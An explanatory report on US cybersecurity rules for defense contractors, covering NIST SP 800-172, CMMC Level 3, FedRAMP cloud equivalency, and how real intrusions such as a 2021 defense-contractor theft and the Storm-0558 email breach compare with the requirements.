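The department published a cost estimate alongside the draft. Inside Government Contracts' *NIST Announces and Seeks Public Comment on 800-171 Update and Related Documents* (2019) reports that the department expected the requirements to affect less than 0.05% of the contractors that handle its CUI. (The article prints the number in square brackets, so it may be a correction.) The main expense was isolation, which generally meant separating the computers used to develop a critical program from those used for other CUI or for commercial products. The machine shop could have to buy and run a second network. The department said contractors could typically charge such costs to the government,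 but a company that sells commercial goods at a fixed price would have to recover them through its prices.

The estimate went up to $66 million in total. A later forecast helps to explain that number. An earlier version of the proposed government-wide CUI rule, summarised by PolicyRisk, expected about 160 contractors to need SP 800-172:

| Size of company | Number expected | Initial cost for each | Total |
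|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | $202,500 | $20.25 million |
| Medium | 20 | $1,000,000 | $20 million |
| Large | 40 | $2,315,000 | $92.6 million |

The total is $132.85 million, plus 20% of the initial cost every year after that. Half as many companies of each size would cost $66.4 million, so the 2019 estimate probably used the same prices and assumed about 80 companies.

### What the commenters objected to

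Johnson (2019) reports in *Making sense of DOD's cyber requirements* that NIST received more than 600 responses. NIST's *Comments Received on Draft SP 800-171B* lists 45 submissions, so the larger number presumably counts individual comments within them. The senders included Boeing, Raytheon, 13 individual universities and DARPA, the Defense Department's own research agency. Victoria Pillitteri, who co-wrote the draft, said that every requirement had drawn more than a dozen comments.

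Many commenters could not tell whether the draft would apply to them. Five higher-education associations complained in a joint letter, COGR's *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment on SP 800-171B* (2019), that NIST had not given criteria for a critical program or a high value asset. The draft referred readers to two government documents, but these were about federal systems. One of them also suggested that "adversary and criminal interest" might be enough to qualify, which could take in most advanced research. A university could therefore win a grant and only then learn that it needed a deception network. Some public universities need a year or more to complete a large purchase, much longer than most contract negotiations.

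ND-ISAC (2019), a group of about 100 defense companies that share information about threats, also complained that the term "critical program" was undefined. This was the commenters' best argument, because a company can plan for an expensive rule that it knows will apply, but it can't sensibly build a second network on the chance that an agency will someday call its work critical.

The universities also argued that agencies had no authority to add controls beyond those of the CUI programme. This argument was weaker, because the CUI regulation lets an agency require stronger protection through an agreement.

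One university estimated that a deception network, a threat-hunting team and related steps could easily cost it $1 million to $3 million a year. The government's later estimate for a small company was far lower, although a research university has a much larger network to protect. The associations acknowledged that the cost might be limited to an enclave (a separated part of the network), but said the draft didn't give them enough information to tell.

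The draft required a security operations centre staffed around the clock. The universities wanted to use automated tools for some of this work. ND-ISAC objected that companies have few analysts, who would have less time for everything else if they had to watch the part of the network that holds a critical program's files. An intruder could then enter through the less closely watched part. A contractor could avoid this by hiring more analysts, but small companies would find that difficult.

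ND-ISAC's members also thought that refreshing systems twice a year, using diverse components and requiring two people to approve an action would do little against an APT. In their experience, government programs ordered decoys and false information mainly for national security systems, under detailed contracts. The universities added that laboratory equipment such as lasers and mass spectrometers changes so often that there may be no clean earlier state to restore.

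The universities asked why the information was not classified if it was so sensitive. Classification would give everyone a familiar set of rules, but it would also limit the work to people with security clearances, which many of the small suppliers and foreign researchers who now work with CUI do not have. For most universities, this would probably be worse than SP 800-171B.

The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) expected the requirements to spread beyond the few companies the department had in mind, "if history is an indication of the future".

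### What NIST changed

NIST published a second draft in July 2020 under the new number SP 800-172. According to MeriTalk, NIST updated the guidance on scope, made the requirements more flexible, added blanks to some of them, and described each requirement's intended effects on the adversary.

The final edition of SP 800-172, published in February 2021, no longer requires the operations centre to work around the clock. It leaves the hours blank for the agency or the contractor to fill in. The Defense Department later filled the blank with "24/7", but it allows remote and on-call staff. A small company can therefore have an analyst on call at home overnight, which is much cheaper than a night shift.

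NIST's second draft still had no guidance on which programs or assets qualify, which was the main complaint (JD Supra, 2020). The draft also let agencies select a subset of the requirements. This can lower a contractor's costs but makes planning harder, because the contractor has to guess whether the enhanced requirements will apply and, if so, which ones.

Defense Department officials were less accommodating. Katie Arrington, then setting up CMMC, argued that a weapon's price hardly matters if an adversary has already stolen its design. FCW (2019) quotes her as wanting to "change the culture" of contractors that worried about cost and schedule while ignoring security.

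### Who decides now

Agencies still decide which programs qualify, which enhanced requirements apply and whether to write them into an agreement. If an agency doesn't write them in, the contractor only has to meet the baseline, however important the program is.

The Department of Homeland Security defines "high value asset", but Alan McClelland, a specialist at the department, told FCW in 2019 that the definition was "open to interpretation" and that agencies decided for themselves which assets met it. The definition did not cover military assets.

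For defense contracts, the program manager or the office that needs the work chooses the security level. The regulation, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), requires them to base the choice on the type of information involved, but lets the department waive the CMMC requirement before it invites bids. A program manager has some reason to choose a lower level, since a higher one reduces the number of bidders and raises the price. The damage from stolen drawings may also appear years later, for example in another country's missile, when someone else is running the program.

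### What the Defense Department chose for Level 3

CMMC Level 3 uses 24 of the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition. The department filled in the blanks itself, so every Level 3 contractor works to the same values:

| Family | Requirements in CMMC Level 3 |
|---|---|
| Access control | Access only from equipment that the organisation owns or issues (3.1.2e); secure transfers between security domains (3.1.3e) |
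| Awareness and training | Training at least yearly on APTs and social engineering (3.2.1e); practical exercises suited to each role (3.2.2e) |
| Configuration management | A trusted source for approved components (3.4.1e); automatic detection of unauthorised or badly configured ones (3.4.2e); an automated inventory (3.4.3e) |
| Identification and authentication | Machines that prove their identity to each other (3.5.1e); a block on unknown or badly configured machines (3.5.3e) |
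| Incident response | A 24/7 security operations centre (3.6.1e); a response team that can deploy within 24 hours (3.6.2e) |
| Personnel security | Protection of systems if damaging information emerges about somebody with access to CUI (3.9.2e) |
| Risk assessment | Threat intelligence (3.11.1e); threat hunting (3.11.2e); automated analysis to predict risks (3.11.3e); written reasons for the chosen security measures (3.11.4e); a check at least yearly that they work (3.11.5e); monitoring of supply chain risks (3.11.6e); a supply chain plan (3.11.7e) |
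| Security assessment | Penetration tests at least yearly (3.12.1e) |
| System and communications protection | Physical or logical isolation (3.13.4e) |
| System and information integrity | Integrity checks on essential software (3.14.1e); coverage or separation of special equipment, such as industrial machines (3.14.3e); use of threat indicators to detect intruders (3.14.6e) |

Some of the department's values are strict, but others are loose enough to weaken the requirement. For example, contractors must hunt for threats "on an on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant". A contractor could read this as permission to wait for a sign of trouble, which would defeat the purpose of hunting.

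The department left out 11 requirements. Seven of them match measures that the universities' letter or ND-ISAC's covering letter had criticised in 2019:

| Requirement left out | What it involves | Criticised by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.1e | Two people approve critical actions | ND-ISAC |
| 3.5.2e | Automated password management where multifactor authentication isn't possible | |
| 3.9.1e | Enhanced screening of staff | Universities |
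| 3.13.1e | Diverse components | ND-ISAC and universities |
| 3.13.2e | Unpredictability | Universities |
| 3.13.3e | Deception | ND-ISAC and universities |
| 3.13.5e | Moving functions and data around | Universities |
| 3.14.2e | Continuous monitoring for suspicious behaviour | |
| 3.14.4e | Refresh from trusted sources | ND-ISAC and universities |
| 3.14.5e | Removal of CUI that is no longer needed | |
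| 3.14.7e | Checks that critical software and hardware work correctly | |

The overlap doesn't prove that the comments influenced the department. Commenters criticised every requirement in the draft, and the department kept several that the universities disliked, including threat hunting and the operations centre. The department may instead have preferred measures that assessors already knew how to check. An assessor can confirm fairly easily that a company has an inventory, but would struggle to judge whether a decoy is convincing.

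Some omissions matter less than they seem to. The baseline already requires contractors to monitor their systems for attacks, and analysts in an operations centre would have to do this anyway. Omitting diversity is also easy to defend, because it is costly and the evidence for it is indirect. Omitting deception is harder to defend, because it has better experimental support than many of the measures the department kept.

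The two hardest omissions to justify are two-person approval and the removal of old CUI, since neither needs exotic technology. Under the current rules, the machine shop could finish a missile contract, keep the drawings on a server for ten years and still pass a Level 3 assessment.

The 2026 revision of SP 800-172 has made the list partly obsolete, but CMMC will keep using the 2021 text until the department makes a new rule, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. Seven of the 11 requirements that the department left out are still in the draft that NIST published in September 2025: two-person approval, diversity, unpredictability, deception, relocation, refresh and the removal of old information. If the final text follows that draft, at most four of the 12 requirements that NIST withdrew come from those 11, so at least eight of the 24 in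 Level 3 no longer exist under their old numbers in NIST's current edition. Much of their content probably survives in other requirements.

### Who has to reach Level 3, and who checks

The department's forecast grew nearly twentyfold after 2019, when its estimate implied about 80 companies. The cost analysis in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) estimated that about 1,500 organisations would need Level 3, most of them small businesses. That is still less than 1% of the roughly 221,000 organisations that the department expected CMMC to cover. Hogan Lovells was right to expect some spread, at least in the department's plans.

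A contractor first needs a Level 2 certificate from an independent assessor for the same systems. Government assessors from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the agency that manages defense contracts, then check the 24 requirements. The contractor must repeat both assessments every three years. If it narrowly fails, it may receive a conditional status and 180 days to close the remaining gaps.

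The 2026 suspension of CMMC's later phases has put this on hold. A program manager who worries about an APT can still write enhanced requirements directly into a contract, but would have to arrange another way to check that the contractor meets them.

### Should the tier be wider?

The practical argument for a narrow tier is strong. At the government's cost estimate for a small company, extending the enhanced requirements to another 10,000 firms would take about $2 billion at the start and $400 million a year afterwards. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, says there are too few independent assessors even for Level 2, and Level 3 assessments depend on one government office.

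Many contractors had not met the baseline either. The Government Contractor describes a July 2019 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, which found contractors with weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unfixed known flaws. An intelligence service does not need an undiscovered flaw to enter such a company. Spending on the basic measures would do more good there than spending on decoys.

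The argument for applying the enhanced requirements more widely rests partly on the claim that state-sponsored attackers seek out weakly protected companies. RAND (2020) describes foreign actors as stealing large amounts of sensitive data from defense companies "every day". Arrington told a NIST advisory board in 2019 that these adversaries weren't attacking the most important systems at their strongest point: "They're going to the lowest tier to gain access, and they're patient." If she is right, strong protection at a few large companies will push some attacks towards their suppliers.

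Under the CMMC regulation, if a prime contractor needs Level 3, the minimum for a subcontractor that handles CUI for the same contract is only Level 2. The company that assembles a missile might therefore have an operations centre, threat hunters and isolated networks, but email a bracket drawing to a machine shop that has none of them. The department created this gap. NIST had written the enhanced requirements for any nonfederal system that holds a critical program's designated CUI, whatever the size of the company.

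To apply the enhanced requirements only where they are needed, the department also has to know which contractors hold the information. The same 2019 audit found that its offices did not always know which contracts involved CUI and kept inconsistent records of which contractors held it.

On balance, the department is right not to impose the whole list on thousands of small firms, but it would do better to apply the tier to every supplier that receives a critical program's information, and to send those suppliers less of it. A shop that makes one bracket rarely needs the drawings for the rest of the missile. For shops that can't afford an operations centre, the department could start by requiring two-person approval and the deletion of old files, though it would first have to add both to its own list.

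## How have these measures fared against real intruders?

The most direct test of SP 800-171 would compare how often intruders steal from contractors that meet it and from contractors that don't. The Defense Department did not plan for such a test when it set up CMMC. Around the time of CMMC's redesign in November 2021, GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had no measures of results, such as reduced risk to sensitive information, and had not decided when or how to analyse the data from its pilot.

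The department now has some of the data it would need to compare breaches at certified and uncertified contractors. Defense contractors must report cyber incidents, and about 2,000 have earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025, according to *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) by The Cyber AB, which accredits the firms that carry out CMMC assessments. But comparing the two groups' incident reports would be misleading, because a company with good logs detects more of its intruders. Suppose intruders enter one company in ten in both groups, and certified companies notice 80% of the intrusions while the others notice 20%. The certified companies would then report four times as many breaches per company, although they were no easier to break into. Self-assessed scores are no better as a guide. Poireault's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not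 Be Accurate* (2026) reports that the scores have reached a record high while contractors doubt the accuracy of their own.

The remaining evidence is individual cases. These are also a biased sample, because the public hears only about intrusions that someone detected and chose to describe. But they record what the intruders did, so one can compare those actions with the requirements.

### A year inside a defense company

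In October 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the National Security Agency described a theft from an unnamed defense contractor. CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* concludes that several advanced persistent threat (APT) groups had probably broken into the company's network, and that some had stayed for a long time.

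Some of the intruders reached the company's Microsoft Exchange mail server as early as mid-January 2021. CISA does not know how they got in. Within four hours they had searched employees' mailboxes and used a stolen administrator's account to reach the server through an interface meant for other software. They returned in early February using the same account. A few days later, they spent three days learning about the network and collecting files from shared drives, including sensitive contract information. They packed the files into pieces of about three megabytes and left them on the mail server to take away later. NIST published the first edition of SP 800-172 on February 2, about two weeks after the intruders first got in.

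In early March the intruders used four flaws in Exchange to install 17 web shells, small programs that let an outsider run commands on a server through its web pages. Later that month they installed another remote-control tool on the mail server and two other machines. From late July to mid-October they used a custom program, CovalentStealer, to copy the remaining sensitive files to a Microsoft OneDrive folder. They had tailored it to this victim by including the locations of the company's documents and its users' login details.

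CISA began responding in November 2021, after the copying had ended. The intruders kept their access until mid-January 2022, probably because they had valid passwords.

The accounts the intruders used included a former employee's and a service account, one used by machines rather than people. The service account belonged to the company's multifunction office devices, which print, scan and copy. The intruders used it to log in to the company's webmail from outside, then gave it the right to open other people's mailboxes.

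### What the requirements would have changed

The table lists the main steps with the requirements relevant to each. The judgements assume that a company applied each requirement properly and that the intruders did nothing different in response.

| What the intruders did | Baseline (Revision 2) | Enhanced requirements (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in as a former employee | Should have prevented it: protect systems when staff leave (3.9.2), disable unused accounts (3.5.6) | Might have revealed it: monitor accounts for unusual use (03.01.08E) |
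| Logged in to webmail with the office devices' account | Should have prevented it: limit each account to the functions it needs (3.1.2, 3.1.5) | Might have revealed it, by the same monitoring |
| Let that account open other mailboxes | Should have recorded it: log the use of administrators' powers (3.1.7) | Might have prevented it: two people approve such changes (03.01.01E) |
| Installed web shells through flaws in Exchange | Little help at first: correct flaws promptly (3.14.1) | Would have deleted them, though not the stolen passwords: regular rebuilds (03.14.15E) |
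| Collected files from shared drives | Might have slowed it: least privilege (3.1.5), internal boundaries (3.13.1) | Might have slowed or revealed it: isolation (03.13.04E), decoys (03.13.08E) |
| Copied files to OneDrive | Might have revealed it: watch outbound traffic (3.14.6) | Better chance of revealing it: alerts when CUI leaves its usual paths (03.14.17E) |
| Stayed for a year | Might have shortened it: review the logs (3.3.1, 3.3.5) | Better chance of shortening it: threat hunting (03.11.02E) |

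CISA puts multifactor authentication first among its recommended actions. It would have made the stolen passwords much less useful, but only if it covered every way into the mail server, including both the webmail page and the interface for other software. The office devices' account is harder to protect this way because devices such as copiers can't enter a code sent to a phone, so the company would have had to block the account from logging in remotely. A contractor could therefore truthfully report that its staff use multifactor authentication and still have left an account like this open to remote login.

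Patching would have given limited protection. Microsoft released fixes for the four Exchange flaws on March 2, 2021, and the intruders used the flaws in early March, so the company had a few days at most to install them. A contractor that installed urgent updates within two weeks would have been too late. The intruders had also been inside since January, and patching would not have removed them.

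Poor monitoring seems to have hurt the company most. About 40 weeks passed between mid-January and the start of CISA's response, so even a weekly review of the logs would have given staff about 40 chances to notice an administrator's account connecting through a commercial privacy service, or a former employee's account being used to read email. CISA used the company's logs to reconstruct the intruders' movements, so the logs contained at least some of the evidence.

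How well the more unusual measures work depends on how fast the intruder is. The intruders took only four hours to steal from the mailboxes. A nightly rebuild would come too late to prevent a theft that fast 83% of the time, assuming the intruder arrives at a random time. It might have hampered the slower theft from the shared drives.

This evidence somewhat overstates how effective the defences would be. An APT adapts, and these groups could exploit undisclosed flaws and had custom software and plenty of time. If the company had closed the former employee's account, the intruders would presumably have looked for another. Still, even groups with those resources made heavy use of ordinary weaknesses that the baseline covers.

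### The theft from a Navy contractor

In January and February 2018, intruders copied 614 gigabytes of data from a company working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which develops submarines and underwater weapons. According to SecurityWeek, investigators told the *Washington Post* that a division of China's Ministry of State Security in Guangdong was responsible. The data included information on sensors, submarine cryptographic systems and a project called Sea Dragon. *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (Defense News, 2018) describes Sea Dragon as a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines.

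The press accounts don't describe how the intruders got in, so naming the requirement that would have kept them out would be guesswork. The defense contract clause had given companies until December 31, 2017, to implement SP 800-171, and the first breach came within weeks of that deadline. Either the contractor had missed the deadline, or it had implemented the requirements and they failed to stop the intruders. The public record does not show which.

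Spread evenly over the two months, 614 gigabytes is about 10 gigabytes a day, which might not stand out at a company that regularly exchanges large engineering files. A limit of one gigabyte an hour on outgoing traffic would not have stopped theft at that rate, since it allows 24 gigabytes a day. To catch this kind of theft, a company has to know where its sensitive files normally go and investigate when they go somewhere else. The baseline requires general monitoring for attacks, while the enhanced requirements include an alert on unusual movements of CUI, which is aimed at this kind of theft.

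Defense News reports that the material was highly sensitive but was stored on the contractor's unclassified network. Neither NIST document can correct an earlier decision to put too much information in one place, though deleting old files (03.14.05E) would leave less to steal.

### Matching requirements to attackers' techniques

Security specialists often try to judge how effective security controls are by using a mapping, which lists the controls that address each attack technique. The techniques come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK groups attackers' aims at each stage, such as getting in or avoiding notice, as tactics, and the ways of achieving them as techniques. Such mappings exist for SP 800-53, and because NIST derived the SP 800-171 requirements for contractors from SP 800-53, a company can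 trace the mappings across to SP 800-171.

A completed mapping is useful for finding techniques that no control addresses, but it shows little about whether the controls work. CISA's ATT&CK table for the theft from the unnamed defense company lists 31 different techniques and sub-techniques under ten tactics. "Valid accounts" (the use of genuine login details) appears under more tactics than any other technique, including getting in, staying in and gaining more privileges. A company that addressed the other 30 techniques but had a poor defense against this one could report 97% coverage and still have its files stolen.

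A control can also be mapped to a technique and still fail to stop it. The intruders renamed the compression program they used for packing files so that it looked like part of VMware, a common business product. SP 800-171 requires contractors to block unauthorised software or to allow only authorised software (3.4.8), and a mapping would count this as addressing the disguise whether or not the company's blocking tool could detect it. The disguise would work against a tool that recognised programs by their names, but not against one that compared a fingerprint of each program with an approved list.

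Other techniques are nearly impossible to forbid. Eight of the entries describe ways of looking around, and the intruders did much of this with standard Windows commands that list a computer's settings, connections and running programs. Administrators use the same commands every day, so the company could log them and look for odd patterns, but it couldn't switch them off.

The table also omits the Exchange flaws and the web shells, although CISA describes both in its account of the intrusion. Anyone who relied only on the table would conclude that patching was irrelevant to the case.

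### What contractors and assessors say works

When the Defense Department suspended part of CMMC in July 2026, it asked industry which controls brought "actual risk reduction". The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, took the question as a sign that the department might require fewer than all 110 controls.

Three published submissions contain eight separate answers. Six are from unnamed companies whose views the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement collected in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). The seventh is from the Cyber AB, in a submission with the same title, and the eighth is from the assessment firm Redspin, in *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026).

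| Measure | Answers that name it (of eight) |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | 6 |
| Least privilege and other limits on access | 6 |
| Finding and patching flaws | 4 |
| Logging and review of logs | 4 |
| Dividing the network into segments | 3 |
| Software that detects suspicious behaviour on individual computers | 3 |
| Encryption | 2 |
| Email filtering | 2 |
| Staff training | 1 |

(One company named the whole access and identity families, which the table counts under the top two measures. Another considered the full set effective and singled out nothing.)

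The agreement on the top two is some evidence in their favor, because the respondents want different things. The Cyber AB and Redspin have an interest in assessments, while several of the companies would like fewer. But eight answers out of more than 1,100 are a tiny sample, and these respondents may partly be repeating standard industry advice. Redspin cites incident data from its clients but gives no figures.

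One of the Coalition's companies says that removing administrator rights from ordinary users stopped roughly 80% of opportunistic malware, and that hardware login keys effectively ended password theft as a way into its networks. It doesn't explain how it counted, and it could count only the attacks it noticed. It had also introduced software restrictions and behaviour monitoring, so some of the benefit may have come from those. It also warns that attackers routinely get around text-message codes and approval prompts on phones. Under Revision 2, these weaker methods qualify as multifactor authentication, so a contractor can meet the requirement that respondents rate most highly without getting the protection the company reports from hardware keys.

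Two of the measures in the table are not themselves baseline requirements. NIST left spam filtering out of SP 800-171, yet one small manufacturer calls email filtering and training its most valuable protections. Behaviour-detecting software goes beyond the baseline's rules on malicious code and monitoring. Another company lists it under requirement 3.14.9, which does not exist, because the 3.14 family ends at 3.14.7. This minor error suggests that some respondents started from the products they like and then looked for a matching requirement.

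The Cyber AB and the small manufacturer disagree most about logs. The Cyber AB says that logging, together with prepared automatic responses, allows a company to deal with an intrusion "in minutes versus months". The small manufacturer says logging is among its most burdensome requirements relative to the benefit, because much of the work is proving to an assessor that the logs exist. Both can be right. The defense company that CISA investigated had logs good enough for an investigation, but they did not protect the company, presumably because nobody was reading them closely enough. If the department wants to lighten the logging requirements, it should cut the evidence that contractors prepare for assessors and keep the regular review.

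The lists also show the danger of choosing requirements by popularity. Only one respondent, Redspin, singled out the prompt removal of old accounts, a cheap, routine task that is easy to forget. In the CISA case, removing them promptly would have closed one of the routes the intruders used.

### Requirements not met, and requirements not enough

A breach can happen because a contractor has not met the requirements of SP 800-171, in which case better checking would help. It can also happen to a contractor that has met them, in which case stronger requirements would help. MITRE (2024), commenting on the proposed CMMC rule, cited intrusions since 2017 to argue for independent, in-person audits. The intrusions support this argument well only if most of them happened because contractors had neglected the requirements.

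The limited evidence suggests that contractors neglected the requirements. The inspector general's 2019 audit found basic lapses at contractors more than a year after the deadline for meeting the baseline. In the CISA case, the accounts belonging to the former employee and the office devices also suggest lapses in basic requirements. However, contractors' scores are not public, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 110 requirements the company had met.

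Some of what happened there would probably have happened to a compliant company too. The intruders exploited the Exchange flaws before most organisations could have fixed them. They sent files to a cloud service that many businesses allow, and timed the transfers to blend in with normal traffic. A contractor that adequately reviewed its logs every week might have missed all of this.

The distinction between the two kinds of failure is also not entirely clear, because it depends on who decides whether a requirement is met. One of the Coalition's respondents complains that consultants and assessors can reach different conclusions about the same system, so two certified companies may not be equally protected. A lenient assessor might accept a system that blocks software by file name, or ignore the copier's account. If intruders then used either weakness, the company would count as compliant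 in one set of statistics and as negligent in another.

Penetration testing would avoid some of these problems. The Cyber AB wants CMMC to add penetration tests, which the baseline does not require, with grants to make them affordable. These tests can show whether a tester got in because the contractor neglected a requirement, such as closing a former employee's account, or because the standard has a gap that leaves even a fully compliant system exposed. The department could learn the same from real breaches by having its own assessors check, after each serious theft, which requirements the contractor was meeting when the intruder got in. It could then publish the totals without naming the companies.

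## What protection is required when the information sits in a commercial cloud?

The machine shop in the earlier examples kept its drawings on its own server. Many contractors instead rent storage, email and computing from a cloud provider, which owns most of the machines that hold the information. The Defense Department's contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, sets a separate rule for those machines.

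A contractor that puts CUI in an outside cloud must ensure that the provider meets security requirements "equivalent" to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, according to the clause quoted in JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors*. The provider must also follow the clause's rules on matters such as reporting incidents and preserving evidence. The department reorganised its cybersecurity clauses in February 2026, but this one kept its number and duties, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

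### What FedRAMP Moderate contains

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's approval scheme for cloud services. Its Moderate baseline adds controls to the moderate set in SP 800-53. Schellman's *FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Providers Explained* (2024) puts the total at 323.

FedRAMP Moderate requires much stricter protection for the bracket drawing on a cloud server than SP 800-171 requires on the shop's own computers. It keeps the spam filtering, automatic alerts and checks for altered software that NIST cut from SP 800-171, and it also requires penetration tests. But both standards are based on how much harm a breach could do, not on any particular attacker.

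A provider seeking an authorisation hires an accredited assessor to test its service. An agency official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, though FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people mistook an authorisation for acceptance of the risk across the whole government.

### The December 2023 memorandum

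Because the contract clause uses the word "equivalent", a contractor may use a cloud that has no FedRAMP authorisation. For years it was unclear what the contractor had to show, until the department settled this in a memorandum dated December 21, 2023, which Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo* quotes. An equivalent service must achieve "100 percent compliance" with the latest Moderate baseline, and an assessor that FedRAMP recognises must confirm it.

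The contractor must hold a file of evidence with four main parts:

- the provider's security plan, including its policies, inventory and incident response plan
- the assessor's plan for testing the service
- the assessor's report, with the results of scans and penetration tests
- a plan of action, which lists weaknesses and says when the provider will fix them

The plan of action looks out of place in this list because the memorandum doesn't allow unfinished fixes. Summit 7 takes this to mean that the provider can't have such a plan. According to Schellman and slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, the provider must fix everything the assessor found before the service counts as equivalent, but it may use a plan of action for problems that turn up later during routine monitoring.

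*DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Offerings* (Edwards, 2024) adds that the assessment is annual and that the department's own assessors review the evidence. The contractor approves the service for its own use and must report any compromise of the service to the government.

| | FedRAMP authorisation | Equivalency |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the service | An accredited assessor | An accredited assessor |
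| Weaknesses found in the assessment | Some may stay open, with a plan to fix them | The provider must fix all of them first |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | An agency official | The contractor |
| Who answers for the evidence | The provider and the agency | The contractor |

Schellman objects that equivalency is harder to get than authorisation, because a provider with one unmet control out of 323 could be authorised but not equivalent. A small contractor also has little power over a large provider and may struggle even to obtain its security plan.

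David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that the department wanted to give credit to companies whose cloud was not yet authorised. He described an assessor checking whether the provider was "good with" SP 800-171 and what the customer would have to handle if it wasn't. This test is much more lenient than the memorandum's, which requires every control in a larger baseline and doesn't let the customer make up for any the provider lacks. McKeown acknowledged the confusion and planned a call with industry.

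A better argument for the strict rule is that it stops contractors from deciding how much risk to take with the government's information. When an agency authorises a service with open weaknesses, a government official has looked at them and accepted the risk. No official does this under equivalency, so without the strict rule the decision would fall to the contractor, such as the owner of a machine shop. But because the rule allows no findings, it also gives the provider, which usually pays the assessor, a strong reason to want a report without any.

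Even Microsoft relied on this route for GCC High, a version of its office software that many defense contractors use. In May 2024, Microsoft employee carleysalmon (2024) offered contractors the evidence file for GCC High in *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* FedRAMP authorised the service that December.

### CMMC and the redesign of FedRAMP

Under the CMMC rule, a contractor may use a cloud that is either authorised or equivalent, and the department's policy defines "equivalent". A CMMC assessor would therefore have asked for the evidence that the memorandum lists. With independent assessments suspended, in most cases only the contractor checks its cloud provider's evidence.

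FedRAMP has since replaced much of what the memorandum refers to. Its new rules took effect on July 4, 2026, with a longer transition for services approved under the old system, which FedRAMP calls Rev5. Approvals are now called "certifications", and four classes, A to D, replace Low, Moderate and High. Under the new system, FedRAMP 20x, Class C replaces Moderate, and FedRAMP (2026) scheduled it to open to applicants on August 31. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028.

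Two of the changes affect equivalency directly. FedRAMP has abolished plans of action, saying that providers mostly used them to tolerate weaknesses for a long time, and now asks for a list of "Accepted Weaknesses" instead. The memorandum still forbids unfinished fixes, even where FedRAMP now lets a provider openly accept the weakness. FedRAMP has also removed most of its values for the blanks in SP 800-53 and lets providers choose their own, so two certified services may have quite different deadlines for the same task.

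Some of the new rules are stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that providers must give notice of some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes.

Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Equivalency*, a 2026 consultancy guide, notes that the department has not updated its memorandum to match. It advises contractors to rely on an independent assessment that relates the service to FedRAMP's current requirements. The advice is sensible, but a contractor that follows it is guessing what the department will accept. Using a service with an existing Moderate authorisation is safer while such authorisations last.

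### Who does what

A certified cloud covers only part of the contractor's duties. Suppose the machine shop moves its email and drawings to an authorised office service. Some of the requirements in SP 800-171 then fall to the provider, some stay with the shop, and several need both:

| Requirement (Revision 2) | Provider's part | Shop's part |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access (3.10.1) | Guards the data centre | Locks up its own laptops and printouts |
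| Software flaws (3.14.1) | Updates the cloud service | Updates its own computers |
| Unused accounts (3.5.6) | Supplies the setting | Closes the account when an engineer leaves |
| Multifactor authentication (3.5.3) | Supplies the feature | Turns it on for every way in |
| Logs (3.3.1, 3.3.5) | Records who opened what | Obtains the logs and reads them |
| Cryptographic keys (3.13.10) | Protects the keys behind its login system | Protects any keys it holds itself |
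| Incidents (3.6.2) | Tells the shop about a breach | Reports it to the government |

A document called the customer responsibility matrix records this division. Physical security of the data centre and closing old accounts are easy to assign. Reviewing logs is more likely to be neglected by both companies, because the provider can truthfully report that it offers logs, and the shop can assume that someone at the provider is reading them. If the useful logs cost extra, the shop may not have them.

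### The theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email that 22 organisations and more than 500 people kept in Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

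When somebody logs in to cloud email, the provider's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and lets the holder in. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make its own tokens and get in without anyone's password. Multifactor authentication didn't stop the group, because the mail service treated a forged token as proof that the login had already succeeded.

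Microsoft's mistakes made the theft much more damaging. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it stopped replacing keys of this type that year, after a manual replacement caused a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still valid. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let tokens signed with it open company and agency mailboxes too. Together, these mistakes gave the group access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". By the time of the report, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key but had not established which was right.

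The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert that its security operations centre had written to detect unusual programs opening mailboxes. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft at first dated the theft from Commerce to June 21, but logs later showed that the group had been reading the department's mail since June 6.

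The Board blames Microsoft's security culture above all and calls the intrusion preventable. But it also found that the government's compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A provider could therefore pass its FedRAMP assessments and still have this weakness. The finding isn't limited to the Moderate baseline, so a higher level of authorisation would not necessarily have helped.

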